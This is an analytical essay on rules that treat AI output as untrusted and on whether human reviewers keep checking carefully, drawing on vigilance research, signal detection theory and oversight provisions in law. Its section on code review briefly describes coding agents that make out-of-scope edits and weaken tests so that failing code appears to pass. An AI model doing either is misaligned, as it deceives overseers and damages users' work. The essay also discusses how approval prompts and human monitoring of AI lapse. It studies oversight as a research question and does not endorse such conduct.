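# Rules that treat AI output as untrusted, and whether reviewers stay alert under them

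## What a default distrust rule is and what it asks of a reviewer

A default distrust rule is an organisation's standing instruction to treat anything an AI system produces as untrusted until a person has checked it. News agencies, software companies and security bodies now issue such rules for generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. They do so because a generative system writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so people can't tell good output from bad by how polished it is. The rule therefore requires a person, the reviewer, to check the output before it is used.

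A default distrust rule is easy to follow on the first day but gets harder as the AI keeps producing sound drafts. A reviewer who has approved four hundred of them in a row must still read the next one as though it might be wrong, and is tempted to rubber-stamp it, approving it without examining its substance. Whether a written instruction can prevent this for months is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on the kind of rule and the kind of lapse.

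### Label, duty and gate

Such a rule can be a label that marks AI output as untrusted, a duty that makes someone responsible for checking it, or a gate that blocks the output or an AI system's next action until someone approves it.

In August 2023, Amanda Barrett told staff at the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, that any output from a generative AI tool "should be treated as unvetted source material" (*Standards around generative AI*). This puts a chatbot's answer in the same category as an anonymous tip or a press release, which reporters already know not to print without checking. Barrett also asked staff to apply their editorial judgement and AP's sourcing standards, but did not specify how thorough a check should be or how an editor would find out if nobody had done one.

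The label had little effect at first, because AP did not let staff use ChatGPT to create publishable content. *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes an interim update that allowed an AI model to translate AP stories into Spanish, provided that a journalist edited and vetted the result. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), staff may now also use AI for early-stage research, transcription, document summaries and headlines, and a journalist must review every output. AP's journalists therefore have more AI output to check, and the rule now looks more like a duty to review than a label. The German press agency dpa also requires a final human review of its reporting.

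Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software to businesses, says developers should treat AI-written code as "untrusted input until validated". The wording comes from software security, where untrusted input means data from outside a program, such as text a visitor types into a web form. The program must test that data before acting on it. Software applies the same test to every entry, which a human reviewer can't be guaranteed to do.

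The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for programmers, words the duty most plainly: "Every AI-assisted change should be reviewed, approved, and attributable to a developer". That developer answers for the change afterwards, and "the AI wrote it" is no excuse. OWASP also tells organisations not to let code skip review because "the AI is usually right". This rule applies even when the AI is usually right, which is when people will find it hardest to follow. OWASP also wants a record of who approved each change, and takes approval to mean that the developer has reviewed and understood it, though the record can't establish that they understood it.

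Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a programming agent, meaning that it acts on a computer directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that by default it "asks users for approval before running commands or modifying files". Users can't forget to answer these permission prompts, because the work stops until they do, but an answer doesn't ensure that they have reviewed the action carefully. Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company has since built a mode in which a program called a classifier decides which actions to allow and which to block.

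### What a careful check involves

The instruction is short, but following it takes many separate checks, as OWASP's advice on code shows. AI tools sometimes suggest software packages that don't exist, and attackers register the invented names and fill them with malicious code, so the reviewer should look up every suggested package before anyone installs it. Agents also change files they weren't asked to change, so the reviewer of a pull request (a change submitted for review before it joins a project's main code) should open every changed file and not rely on the summary. The reviewer should also ask why a test has vanished or now accepts any value instead of one exact value, because an agent can make a failing program appear to pass by weakening the tests.

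OWASP says the most common failure in reviewing agents' code is missing out-of-scope edits. It gives no counts, but its explanation, that reviewers look only at the change they requested, is believable.

Red Hat tells developers never to merge AI output that they have not read, tested and understood. It also concedes that manual review cannot keep up with the speed at which AI produces code. It recommends a series of automatic filters and scans, followed by a human reviewer who is then free to concentrate on architecture, business logic and edge cases. This is sensible, but the filters remove the faults that are easy to find, so the reviewer sees fewer faults, and those that remain are harder to find.

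The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial process control. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Better automation makes this supervision harder. People are bad at watching for rare faults, and Bainbridge drew on research suggesting that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who no longer perform the task also lose the skill they would need to judge it. And when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, or weighs them faster, the operator cannot retrace the decision and can only check whether the result looks acceptable.

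Bainbridge also considered the old remedy of making operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less thought than writing down a number.

Unlike control-room operators, editors and programmers receive drafts one at a time and can often set the pace, so the half-hour figure should not be applied to them. The points about fading skill and about decisions too complex to retrace apply to them much more directly.

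### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to address this worry in law. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, a term psychologists use for following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself.

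This demand is modest, because a provider only has to make awareness possible and the paragraph sets no standard for how many faults the overseers must catch. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a requirement of awareness, and it is hard to imagine what an inspector would look for.

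Article 14 also requires verification before action in one narrow case. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law may waive the need for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

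None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed it in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. So there is no record of how overseers behave under the Article, and it will not cover most everyday writing and programming with AI.

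### Four ways scrutiny can fall

People may check less and less for quite different reasons, which are hard to tell apart from the outside because the visible signs, quicker reviews and fewer objections, are similar.

Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they monitor for them. For example, someone meeting a friend at an airport might study every face at first, then miss the friend forty minutes later. The decline happens within a single sitting, and a break helps.

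Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It builds up over time and depends on the system having a good record. For example, a driver whose satnav has been right all year stops reading road signs and misses the one for a closed bridge ahead.

Habituation means that people respond less to a stimulus as they encounter it repeatedly. For example, people dismiss cookie notices all day and don't remember what the last one offered. Habituation doesn't require believing that the machine is reliable, so a reviewer who thinks an AI system is quite error-prone can still stop noticing the banner that warns of its errors.

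Recalibration means checking less because experience gives good reason to expect fewer errors. For example, a shop owner checks every entry a new bookkeeper makes in the first month, finds nearly all of them correct, and by the summer checks only one in ten.

It would be odd to call the shop owner negligent, because checking takes time, and the effort that makes sense when one entry in ten is wrong may be wasteful when one in a thousand is, unless a single wrong entry could ruin the business. The other kinds of decline can't be defended this way. In vigilance decrement and habituation, checking weakens even though the risk has stayed the same, and complacency is by definition a bigger drop in checking than the risk justifies.

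Recalibration can still go wrong. Reviewers judge a system's reliability by the faults they notice, so they count an output as sound when they miss its faults. A reviewer who starts missing faults will therefore think the system is becoming more reliable and feel justified in checking even less. Recalibration has then become complacency, and the reviewer can't tell from their own experience. A new version of the AI system or a harder type of task can also suddenly make well-earned confidence out of date.

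Read literally, a default distrust rule forbids reviewers from trusting the output more as its record improves. An organisation may have grounds for this, because it can pool the experience of many reviewers and it suffers the consequences of rare disasters that any one reviewer may never see. But it is asking reviewers to act against what their own work has taught them, and one who quietly checks less may be breaking the rule and still behaving sensibly. Evidence that people check less under such a rule therefore doesn't by itself show that they check badly.

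### Which numbers would show it

We need to know what happens to the faulty outputs to tell whether a reviewer is checking less or checking badly. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer stops. The approval rate is the share of all reviewed outputs, sound or faulty, that the reviewer approves.

Organisations usually have the approval rate, because software can log it without anyone knowing which outputs were faulty. Anthropic, for instance, reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. A figure like that sounds damning, but on its own it says almost nothing about the quality of the checking. If *p* is the share of outputs that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

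approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

so a single approval rate is compatible with many combinations of the other three quantities. Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 outputs and each approve 970.

| What the reviewer does | Faulty outputs received | Faulty outputs stopped | Sound outputs stopped | Approval rate | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines everything and finds every fault | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% | 0% |
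| Stops only the most glaring faults | 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| Reads nothing and sends back 30 at random | 200 | 6 (on average) | 24 (on average) | 97% | 3% | 3% |

A reviewer who reads nothing rejects sound and faulty work at the same rate. The approval rate doesn't show this because it counts sound and faulty work together.

A change in a team's approval rate is also unreliable evidence of how alert its reviewers are. Suppose the rate climbs from 90 to 97 per cent over a year. If the AI system improved in that time, so that its share of faulty outputs fell from 10 to 3 per cent, perfect reviewers would produce exactly that rise. If 10 per cent of its outputs are still faulty, the team now approves at least seven faulty outputs in every hundred it reviews.

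The catch rate is much harder to measure. It requires knowing which faults reviewers missed as well as which they caught, which means planting known errors in the work or having a second person check approved outputs. Small numbers also make the rate unreliable. A reviewer who handles 20 outputs a day, 3 per cent of them faulty, sees about 13 faults in a working month. If that reviewer's true catch rate is 80 per cent, the monthly figure can still vary from about 60 to 100 per cent by chance. Detecting a gradual decline would therefore take many reviewers or many months.

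Measuring reviewers' catch rate over time, with and without the rule, would therefore settle the matter. A study could give two matched groups of reviewers the same AI output, most of it sound, apply a default distrust rule to only one group, and follow both for months. It would also need to track false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. If the catch rate under the rule starts higher and stays higher, the rule works. If it starts higher but falls to the other group's level, the rule helps only temporarily. The two groups might also perform the same from the start. No published study appears to have made this comparison, so the case for or against such rules has to rest on evidence about parts of it.

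## Theory: why checking falls when most outputs are sound

Even a diligent, rational reviewer would check less as sound outputs accumulate, so falling scrutiny need not be a sign of laziness. Simple arithmetic shows roughly when such a reviewer would start checking less and which parts of the problem a written instruction could affect, but it doesn't predict how real reviewers behave over months.

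### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Checking takes time, so it pays only if it saves more than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that an output is faulty, *d* the chance that a check finds the fault, *L* the loss avoided by finding it and *c* the cost of the check. A reviewer who wants to save time overall should check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds half of all faults, and each fault found saves the reviewer 100 minutes of repairs later. Checking then saves time on average when *p* is above 5 / (0.5 × 100), or 10 per cent.

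A default distrust rule supplies the reviewer's starting belief. Say it persuades a new reviewer to expect faults in 20 per cent of outputs. Statisticians can write this belief as a Beta distribution, here Beta(2, 8), which gives it about the weight of having already seen two faulty outputs and eight sound ones. If the reviewer learns for certain whether each output was sound, then after *n* sound outputs in a row the expected share of faults is

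2 / (10 + *n*)

After 10 sound outputs this is 2/20, or 10 per cent, and the reviewer is indifferent between checking and not checking. Someone who handles 20 outputs a day reaches that point halfway through the first day.

The organisation may have far more to lose than the reviewer. If each missed fault loses it 1,000 minutes, it wants checking to continue until *p* falls to 1 per cent, which takes 190 sound outputs. From the 10th output to the 190th, skipping the check is a sensible choice for the reviewer rather than carelessness, but it goes against the organisation's interests.

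Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this gap more fully. In their model, workers choose whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, while the institution has its own gains and losses. Workers who are poor at spotting AI errors delegate too much from the institution's point of view, even though they judge their own interests correctly. A small difference in skill can also abruptly switch a worker's best choice from one way of working to another. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models a similarly abrupt change, in which effort drops to zero once the AI is good enough. If these models are right, managers can't count on a gradual decline in checking to warn them.

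Making reviewers bear more of the loss gives them more reason to check, but the stake they need rises as the AI improves. Checking is worthwhile only if the reviewer's stake in each fault is at least *c* / (*p* × *d*). In the example, that is 100 minutes when 10 per cent of outputs are faulty, 1,000 minutes at 1 per cent and 10,000 minutes at 0.1 per cent. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers are risk-neutral, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. The pay required under more elaborate accuracy bonuses also grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

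Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem earlier and call it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, their work implies that a rational organisation might even prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged.

### Why a skilled reviewer misses more when faults are rare

The calculation so far gives every check the same chance of finding a fault. In practice, a reviewer is often unsure after reading an output and must decide how suspicious it has to look before they stop it. Signal detection theory separates this decision from the reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

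*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* uses the example of someone who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. If they see a grey cloud, they should drive in a wet month but cycle in a dry one, because rain is less likely in the dry month, even though their eyesight is the same.

Suppose each output gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion *x*. *Beyond detection rate* explains that sound and faulty items each produce a spread of values, and that the observer responds when the evidence passes a chosen point, called the criterion. Let both spreads be bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound outputs and on *d′* for faulty ones. The distance *d′* (pronounced "d-prime", and unrelated to the *d* above) measures the reviewer's sensitivity.

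If a missed fault and a false alarm cost the same, the reviewer should stop an output once it is more likely to be faulty than sound. The best criterion is therefore the point where the two curves, each scaled by how common its kind of output is, have the same height:

*p* × φ(*x* − *d′*) = (1 − *p*) × φ(*x*)

Here φ is the height of a bell curve centred on 0. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives

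*x* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

When half the outputs are faulty, the logarithm is zero. With *d′* = 2, the criterion is then 1, and 84 per cent of the faulty curve lies above it. When 2 per cent are faulty, the logarithm is ln 49, or about 3.9, and the criterion rises to 2.95. Only 17 per cent of the faulty curve lies above that, so the reviewer catches far fewer faults despite being just as able to detect them.

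The new criterion catches fewer faults but produces fewer mistakes overall, counting both missed faults and wrongly stopped outputs. In 1,000 outputs with 20 faulty ones, a reviewer who kept the old criterion would catch about 17 faults and wrongly stop about 155 sound outputs, for a total of about 158 mistakes. With the new criterion, the reviewer would catch three faults and wrongly stop one or two sound outputs, for a total of about 18.

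If a missed fault is *k* times as harmful as a false alarm, (1 − *p*)/*p* in the formula becomes (1 − *p*)/(*k* × *p*). When *k* is greater than 1, this brings the criterion back down.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Catch rate at *d′* = 2 | False alarm rate at *d′* = 2 | Catch rate at *d′* = 1 | False alarm rate at *d′* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
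| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% | 69% | 31% |
| 10% | Equal | 46% | 2% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 2% | Equal | 17% | 0.2% | 0.03% | Almost 0% |
| 2% | 20 times as high | 71% | 7% | 35% | 8% |

The columns for *d′* = 1 cover faults that are harder to tell from sound work. When such faults are also rare, and missing one does no more harm than a false alarm, the best policy is to approve nearly everything, because suspicion is so unreliable that acting on it does more harm than good.

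AI output may push reviewers in this direction. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that human programmers go wrong in many ways, such as slips, overload and misread specifications, and that a reviewer who thinks differently may notice the resulting errors, whereas a language model produces the most probable continuation, so even its faulty code looks plausible. Spinellis argues for this effect without measuring it, but reviewers have shown low sensitivity in practice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings, which implies a *d′* of about 1.1.

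False alarms, where a reviewer stops a sound output, help distinguish a change in the reviewer's criterion from a loss of ability. A reviewer who only needs more evidence before stopping an output will stop fewer sound outputs as well as fewer faulty ones. If the catch rate falls and false alarms don't, the reviewer has become worse at telling sound outputs from faulty ones.

### The faults a reviewer never hears about

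Reviewers rarely learn about the faults they approved. If 40 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and a reviewer catches half of them, the reviewer sees 20 faults, which suggests an error rate of 2 per cent rather than the true 4 per cent.

This needn't distort the decision whether to check at all. If the true error rate is 4 per cent and checks catch half of the errors, a check is worth 0.04 × 0.5 × *L*. A reviewer who believes that the error rate is 2 per cent and that checks catch everything will value it at 0.02 × 1 × *L*, which is the same amount because the two mistakes cancel out.

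A reviewer who thinks no faults are getting through sees no reason to check for longer, even when the extra time would be worthwhile. Suppose a second 5 minutes of checking would catch half of the remaining faults, and each missed fault wastes 1,000 minutes. The extra 5 minutes would save 0.04 × 0.25 × 1,000, or 10 minutes per output.

Reviewers should also come to trust the AI more slowly when their checks can miss faults. The earlier count of 10 assumed that the reviewer knew each output was sound. If each check has only a 50 per cent chance of catching a fault, the same starting belief takes about 22 clean checks to fall to 10 per cent.

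A reviewer who stops checking loses even the weak evidence that checking provides. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this by assuming that users learn the truth about an AI system only when they verify its work, and that unverified use gives them a noisier and more favorable impression. This assumption is reasonable, but it is not a finding.

People also learn less consistently than the Beta formula implies. The formula updates its estimate after every output and gives a fault the same weight whether it comes early or late. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who worked with an overconfident AI changed their basic trust in it more after its errors than after its successes. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found that feedback sometimes left people's stated beliefs unchanged, or changed them but not how much they relied on the AI.

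In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by an unhelpful assistant's false claims than others were by a helpful assistant's true ones. Yet by the final trial they trusted their assistant as much as the others trusted theirs. So even a reviewer who notices faults may not conclude that the system is unreliable unless someone confirms the suspicion. The figures of 10 and 190 outputs therefore illustrate the incentive but are a poor forecast for any particular person.

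### Recruiters who had a better machine

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models what this means for people working with AI, then tests the model on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. A machine gives a score between 0 and 1, and a more precise machine gives more scores near the correct end. The recruiter can go by the score, or make an effort and find out the truth for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort takes away *C*, so the recruiter makes the effort only when the chance that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise machine leaves the chance in that range less often, so the recruiter makes the effort less often.

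Suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1. If the machine is right 75 per cent of the time on its own, the recruiter investigates 80 per cent of candidates, and the pair gets 1.0 per cent of decisions wrong. If the machine is right 87.5 per cent of the time, the recruiter investigates 41 per cent, and the pair gets 1.6 per cent wrong. If the machine is right 97 per cent of the time, errors fall to about 0.7 per cent. Errors are highest at intermediate accuracy, where the recruiter checks much less but the machine is still often wrong.

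Dell'Acqua also proves that recruiters who underestimate the machine decide at least as accurately as those who judge it correctly, and sometimes more accurately, because their doubt leads them to investigate. This is about as close as the theory comes to proving that distrust rules work, but the proof assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged the applicants' mathematical ability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had measured that ability in a survey of adult skills. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one that was about 75 per cent accurate, about 85 per cent accurate, or practically perfect. They knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice and came with feedback. The main results cover the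 other 32, which came without feedback.

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI followed its advice about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those with the 75 per cent AI. Recruiters with no AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75 per cent AI spent about 10 seconds more, while those with the 85 per cent AI took no longer than recruiters with none. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in how many sections of each application they opened, a second measure of effort.

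The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker than the evidence about effort, at least as measured by time. Recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, about 74.4 per cent with the stronger AI and about 75.4 per cent with the weaker one, and the gap between the last two could easily be chance (p-value 0.52). The weaker AI had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, and even that result was borderline (p-value 0.05 or 0.06).

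Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures, that the recruiters intervened too much on this task. The stronger AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had simply followed it, but their interventions lowered accuracy to 74 per cent. I find this reading of the accuracy figures hard to resist, and it undercuts the assumption that more effort always leads to the right answer.

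### What a label can and cannot change

A label affects the reviewer's starting belief, and how firmly the reviewer holds that belief matters more than how pessimistic it is. If the label doubles the expected error rate to 40 per cent, or Beta(4, 6), the reviewer in the first example stops checking after 30 sound outputs instead of 10. If the reviewer expects the original 20 per cent but holds the belief ten times as firmly, as Beta(20, 80), the reviewer stops after 100. An organisation that had audited 100 outputs and published the results could reasonably ask reviewers to hold a belief that firmly, but a bare instruction to distrust AI hardly justifies it.

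The timing of a warning also matters. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, had people choose 100 times between a button that paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 15 dollars. Some read a warning about the loss at the start and others only after 50 choices. In the version where any loss arrived at the end, people warned early took the risk in 46 per cent of the later choices, compared with 71 per cent for those warned late. This favours announcing a distrust rule before staff get used to the tool. The early group still took the risk often, which wasn't foolish, since the risky button paid more on average.

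Experience may also weaken a warning's effect faster than the Beta formula suggests. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found that people give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience (*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*). Roth, Wänke and Erev found the same in decisions about whether to check something (*Click or Skip*).

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had read instructions describing the AI's record, which served as a label of sorts. But the two AI systems did differ in accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the description. Collins suggests pairing the stronger AI with the weaker one's description, which would come close to testing a distrust label.

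Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, ran a related test on an AI reviewer. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs rather than none. Stated error rates can change how much a reviewer checks, but this result is weak evidence about people because the reviewer was an AI with explicit costs in its prompt.

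A label doesn't change how long a check takes. If better tools halved that time to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer in the first example would keep checking for 30 sound outputs instead of 10. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people scrutinise AI answers, finds that features that make verification easier, such as sources, have more reliable effects than other cues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

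A label also doesn't tell reviewers which faults they missed, or make them bear the consequences. A duty can make them bear the consequences. OWASP's rule, for example, attributes each change to a named developer. If a rule like this made the developer bear 500 of the 1,000 minutes the organisation loses to a missed fault, checking would stay worthwhile for 90 sound outputs.

### When checking less is the right answer

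Sometimes the organisation should want less checking too. Suppose one output in 1,000 is faulty and a missed fault wastes 1,000 minutes. If each check takes five minutes and catches half of the faults, checking 1,000 outputs takes 5,000 minutes and saves 500 on average. A rule requiring these checks would therefore waste about 75 hours.

Even a falling catch rate can be harmless. In Lijo's model, reviewers choose how long to search, and a fault takes 5 minutes to find on average. A missed fault wastes 600 minutes, and a repair takes 10. When 10 per cent of drafts are faulty, the best search time is about 12 minutes, which catches 92 per cent of the faults. When 2 per cent are faulty, it drops to about 4 minutes, which catches 58 per cent. In both cases between eight and nine faulty drafts per 1,000 get through, so the better AI saves time without making the finished work any worse.

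The defence depends on knowing the error rate, though, and misjudging it is worse in one direction than the other. Lijo calculates that a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the effect of missed faults, provided errors are common enough that this reviewer still does some checking. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes, so there is a good argument for starting out distrustful.

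It is also an argument for ending the distrust once the evidence is good enough. By the standard formula that Lijo uses, about 300 audited outputs in a row must be free of faults to give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of outputs are faulty. Outputs that a reviewer only skimmed and approved don't count towards the 300.

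## Laboratory studies of sustained attention and trust in automation

A reviewer who means to check every output can still miss a visible fault. Psychologists have studied failures like this since the Second World War, first in people watching for rare signals and later in people supervising machines. Several of their experiments gave people a warning, an instruction or a responsibility that resembles a rule to distrust AI output by default, though they weren't testing such rules.

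### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched.

Mackworth turned radar operators' job into a laboratory test and published the results in 1948. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a pointer that moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal that the participant had to report. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

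The National Academies report that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the early fall drastic, which is fair if a missed skip could mean a missed submarine, but participants still caught most of the skips. After a break, they performed as well as at the start.

Mackworth also tried two ways of using instructions to keep people alert. One group waited for instructions by telephone while they watched. Waiting made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply after an hour, when a message urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them in advance to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

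The danger-zone briefing is the part of the experiment most like a default distrust rule, because it told people beforehand when to be careful. It did not reduce the decline in vigilance, but a phone call did. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, class the call with the rest break as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If they are right, the call helped because it broke the monotony, regardless of what the caller said. The second display may have distracted people enough to cancel out any benefit of the briefing, so the result is only weak evidence against advance warnings. Telling participants how well they were doing did reduce the decline, but reviewers of AI output rarely get that information.

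Later researchers confirmed the decline many times, though often with poor methods. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal stayed still, the decline was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger when people had to follow something moving, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner complained that experimenters gave participants too little practice and seldom measured how well they could detect the signals when fresh.

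The half-hour figure is also an average. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that the familiar decline in vigilance, steep at first and then flatter, appears in group data but rarely fits any one person. A mandatory break every 30 minutes will therefore come too late for some reviewers and interrupt others unnecessarily.

### Why attention fades

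The two traditional explanations of the vigilance decrement contradict each other. In the overload account, watching for something rare is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. In the underload account, it is so dull that the mind wanders.

Hemmerich and colleagues set out evidence for both accounts. Performance falls further when the task is more demanding or the watcher is short of sleep, as the overload account predicts. But people can also do worse on an easy task alone than with a second task added, and they improve when the work is more varied. In one experiment, performance declined when the mental load was low or high but held steady when it was intermediate. This result would reconcile the two accounts, but researchers have not always been able to replicate it.

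It is also unclear what runs out under the overload account. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, point out that decades of research have produced no agreed definition of "cognitive resources". The brain's total energy use hardly changes when someone takes up a demanding task, so it is too simple to explain a watcher's fatigue as a shortage of energy.

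A third explanation is that people's attention shifts to other goals. In the opportunity-cost model, people constantly weigh the benefit of carrying on against the value of doing something else, often without being aware of it. For example, someone checking a long run of correct invoices gains less and less from each one, while the unanswered email in another window becomes more tempting. They are still able to check the invoices, but they turn their attention to other things. In a related account, people's mental resources stay constant but their control over them weakens, so more of their attention goes to daydreams.

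Each explanation implies a different remedy. A depleted reviewer needs rest, and a bored one needs more varied work. A reviewer who has more worthwhile things to do needs a stronger reason to keep looking. Rewards do improve performance, though Hemmerich and colleagues report that the improvement is brief. A distrust rule provides neither rest nor variety, but it could provide a reason, as long as the reviewer believes somebody cares whether they check. Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly true and that several of these processes often operate at once, which seems the safest reading of the mixed evidence.

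Researchers also disagree about what gets worse. A watcher who misses more signals may have adopted a stricter criterion, lost sensitivity or stopped looking for a few seconds. A stricter criterion is the most consistent finding, and the evidence for lost sensitivity is less secure. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, but Klein and Feltmate explain that short lapses, or a false alarm rate already close to zero, can produce the same pattern. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allowed for lapses, they no longer found evidence of lost sensitivity.

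Lapses of attention matter for reviewers because the usual advice, to be more suspicious, doesn't address them. A reviewer whose eyes pass over a paragraph while thinking about something else never considers it, so a lower threshold for suspicion wouldn't help.

Part of the decline may also be a reasonable adjustment rather than fatigue. Teichner notes that participants usually practised with much more frequent signals than in the real test. They would therefore expect too many signals at first, then adjust as they learned the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation.

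According to the National Academies, people who train with frequent signals go on to perform better than people who train with rare ones, whatever rate they face later. This is encouraging for an organisation that wants new staff to start out suspicious. However, the participants had seen the frequent signals for themselves, whereas a new employee who reads a distrust rule has only been told about AI errors.

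### Rare targets and fresh eyes

People miss rare things even when they are rested. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for a tool, such as a hammer, in cluttered pictures that resembled X-ray images of luggage. The researchers varied the share of pictures that contained a tool, which they called prevalence.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools in 1,000 pictures | Tools missed in 1,000 pictures |
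|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. As in Lijo's model, a lower catch rate did not mean more misses overall, because there were fewer items to miss. Whether three misses in a thousand are acceptable depends on what is missed, such as a hammer or a bomb.

When tools were rare, people also gave up sooner, often deciding that a picture contained no tool in less time than it usually took to find one. Longer searches had rarely turned up a tool, so people stopped making them.

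This low-prevalence effect has a different cause from the vigilance decrement, so it needs a different remedy. It depends on how often targets appear, so a break doesn't reverse it. A reviewer who returns from two weeks' holiday to an AI system with few faults will be rested, but the faults will still be just as rare.

Older vigilance research supports the same conclusion. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun in which participants looked for a slightly larger disk in rows of six. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 per cent. When larger disks were more common, people found more of them and also raised more false alarms, as signal detection theory would predict if people had lowered their criterion for reporting one.

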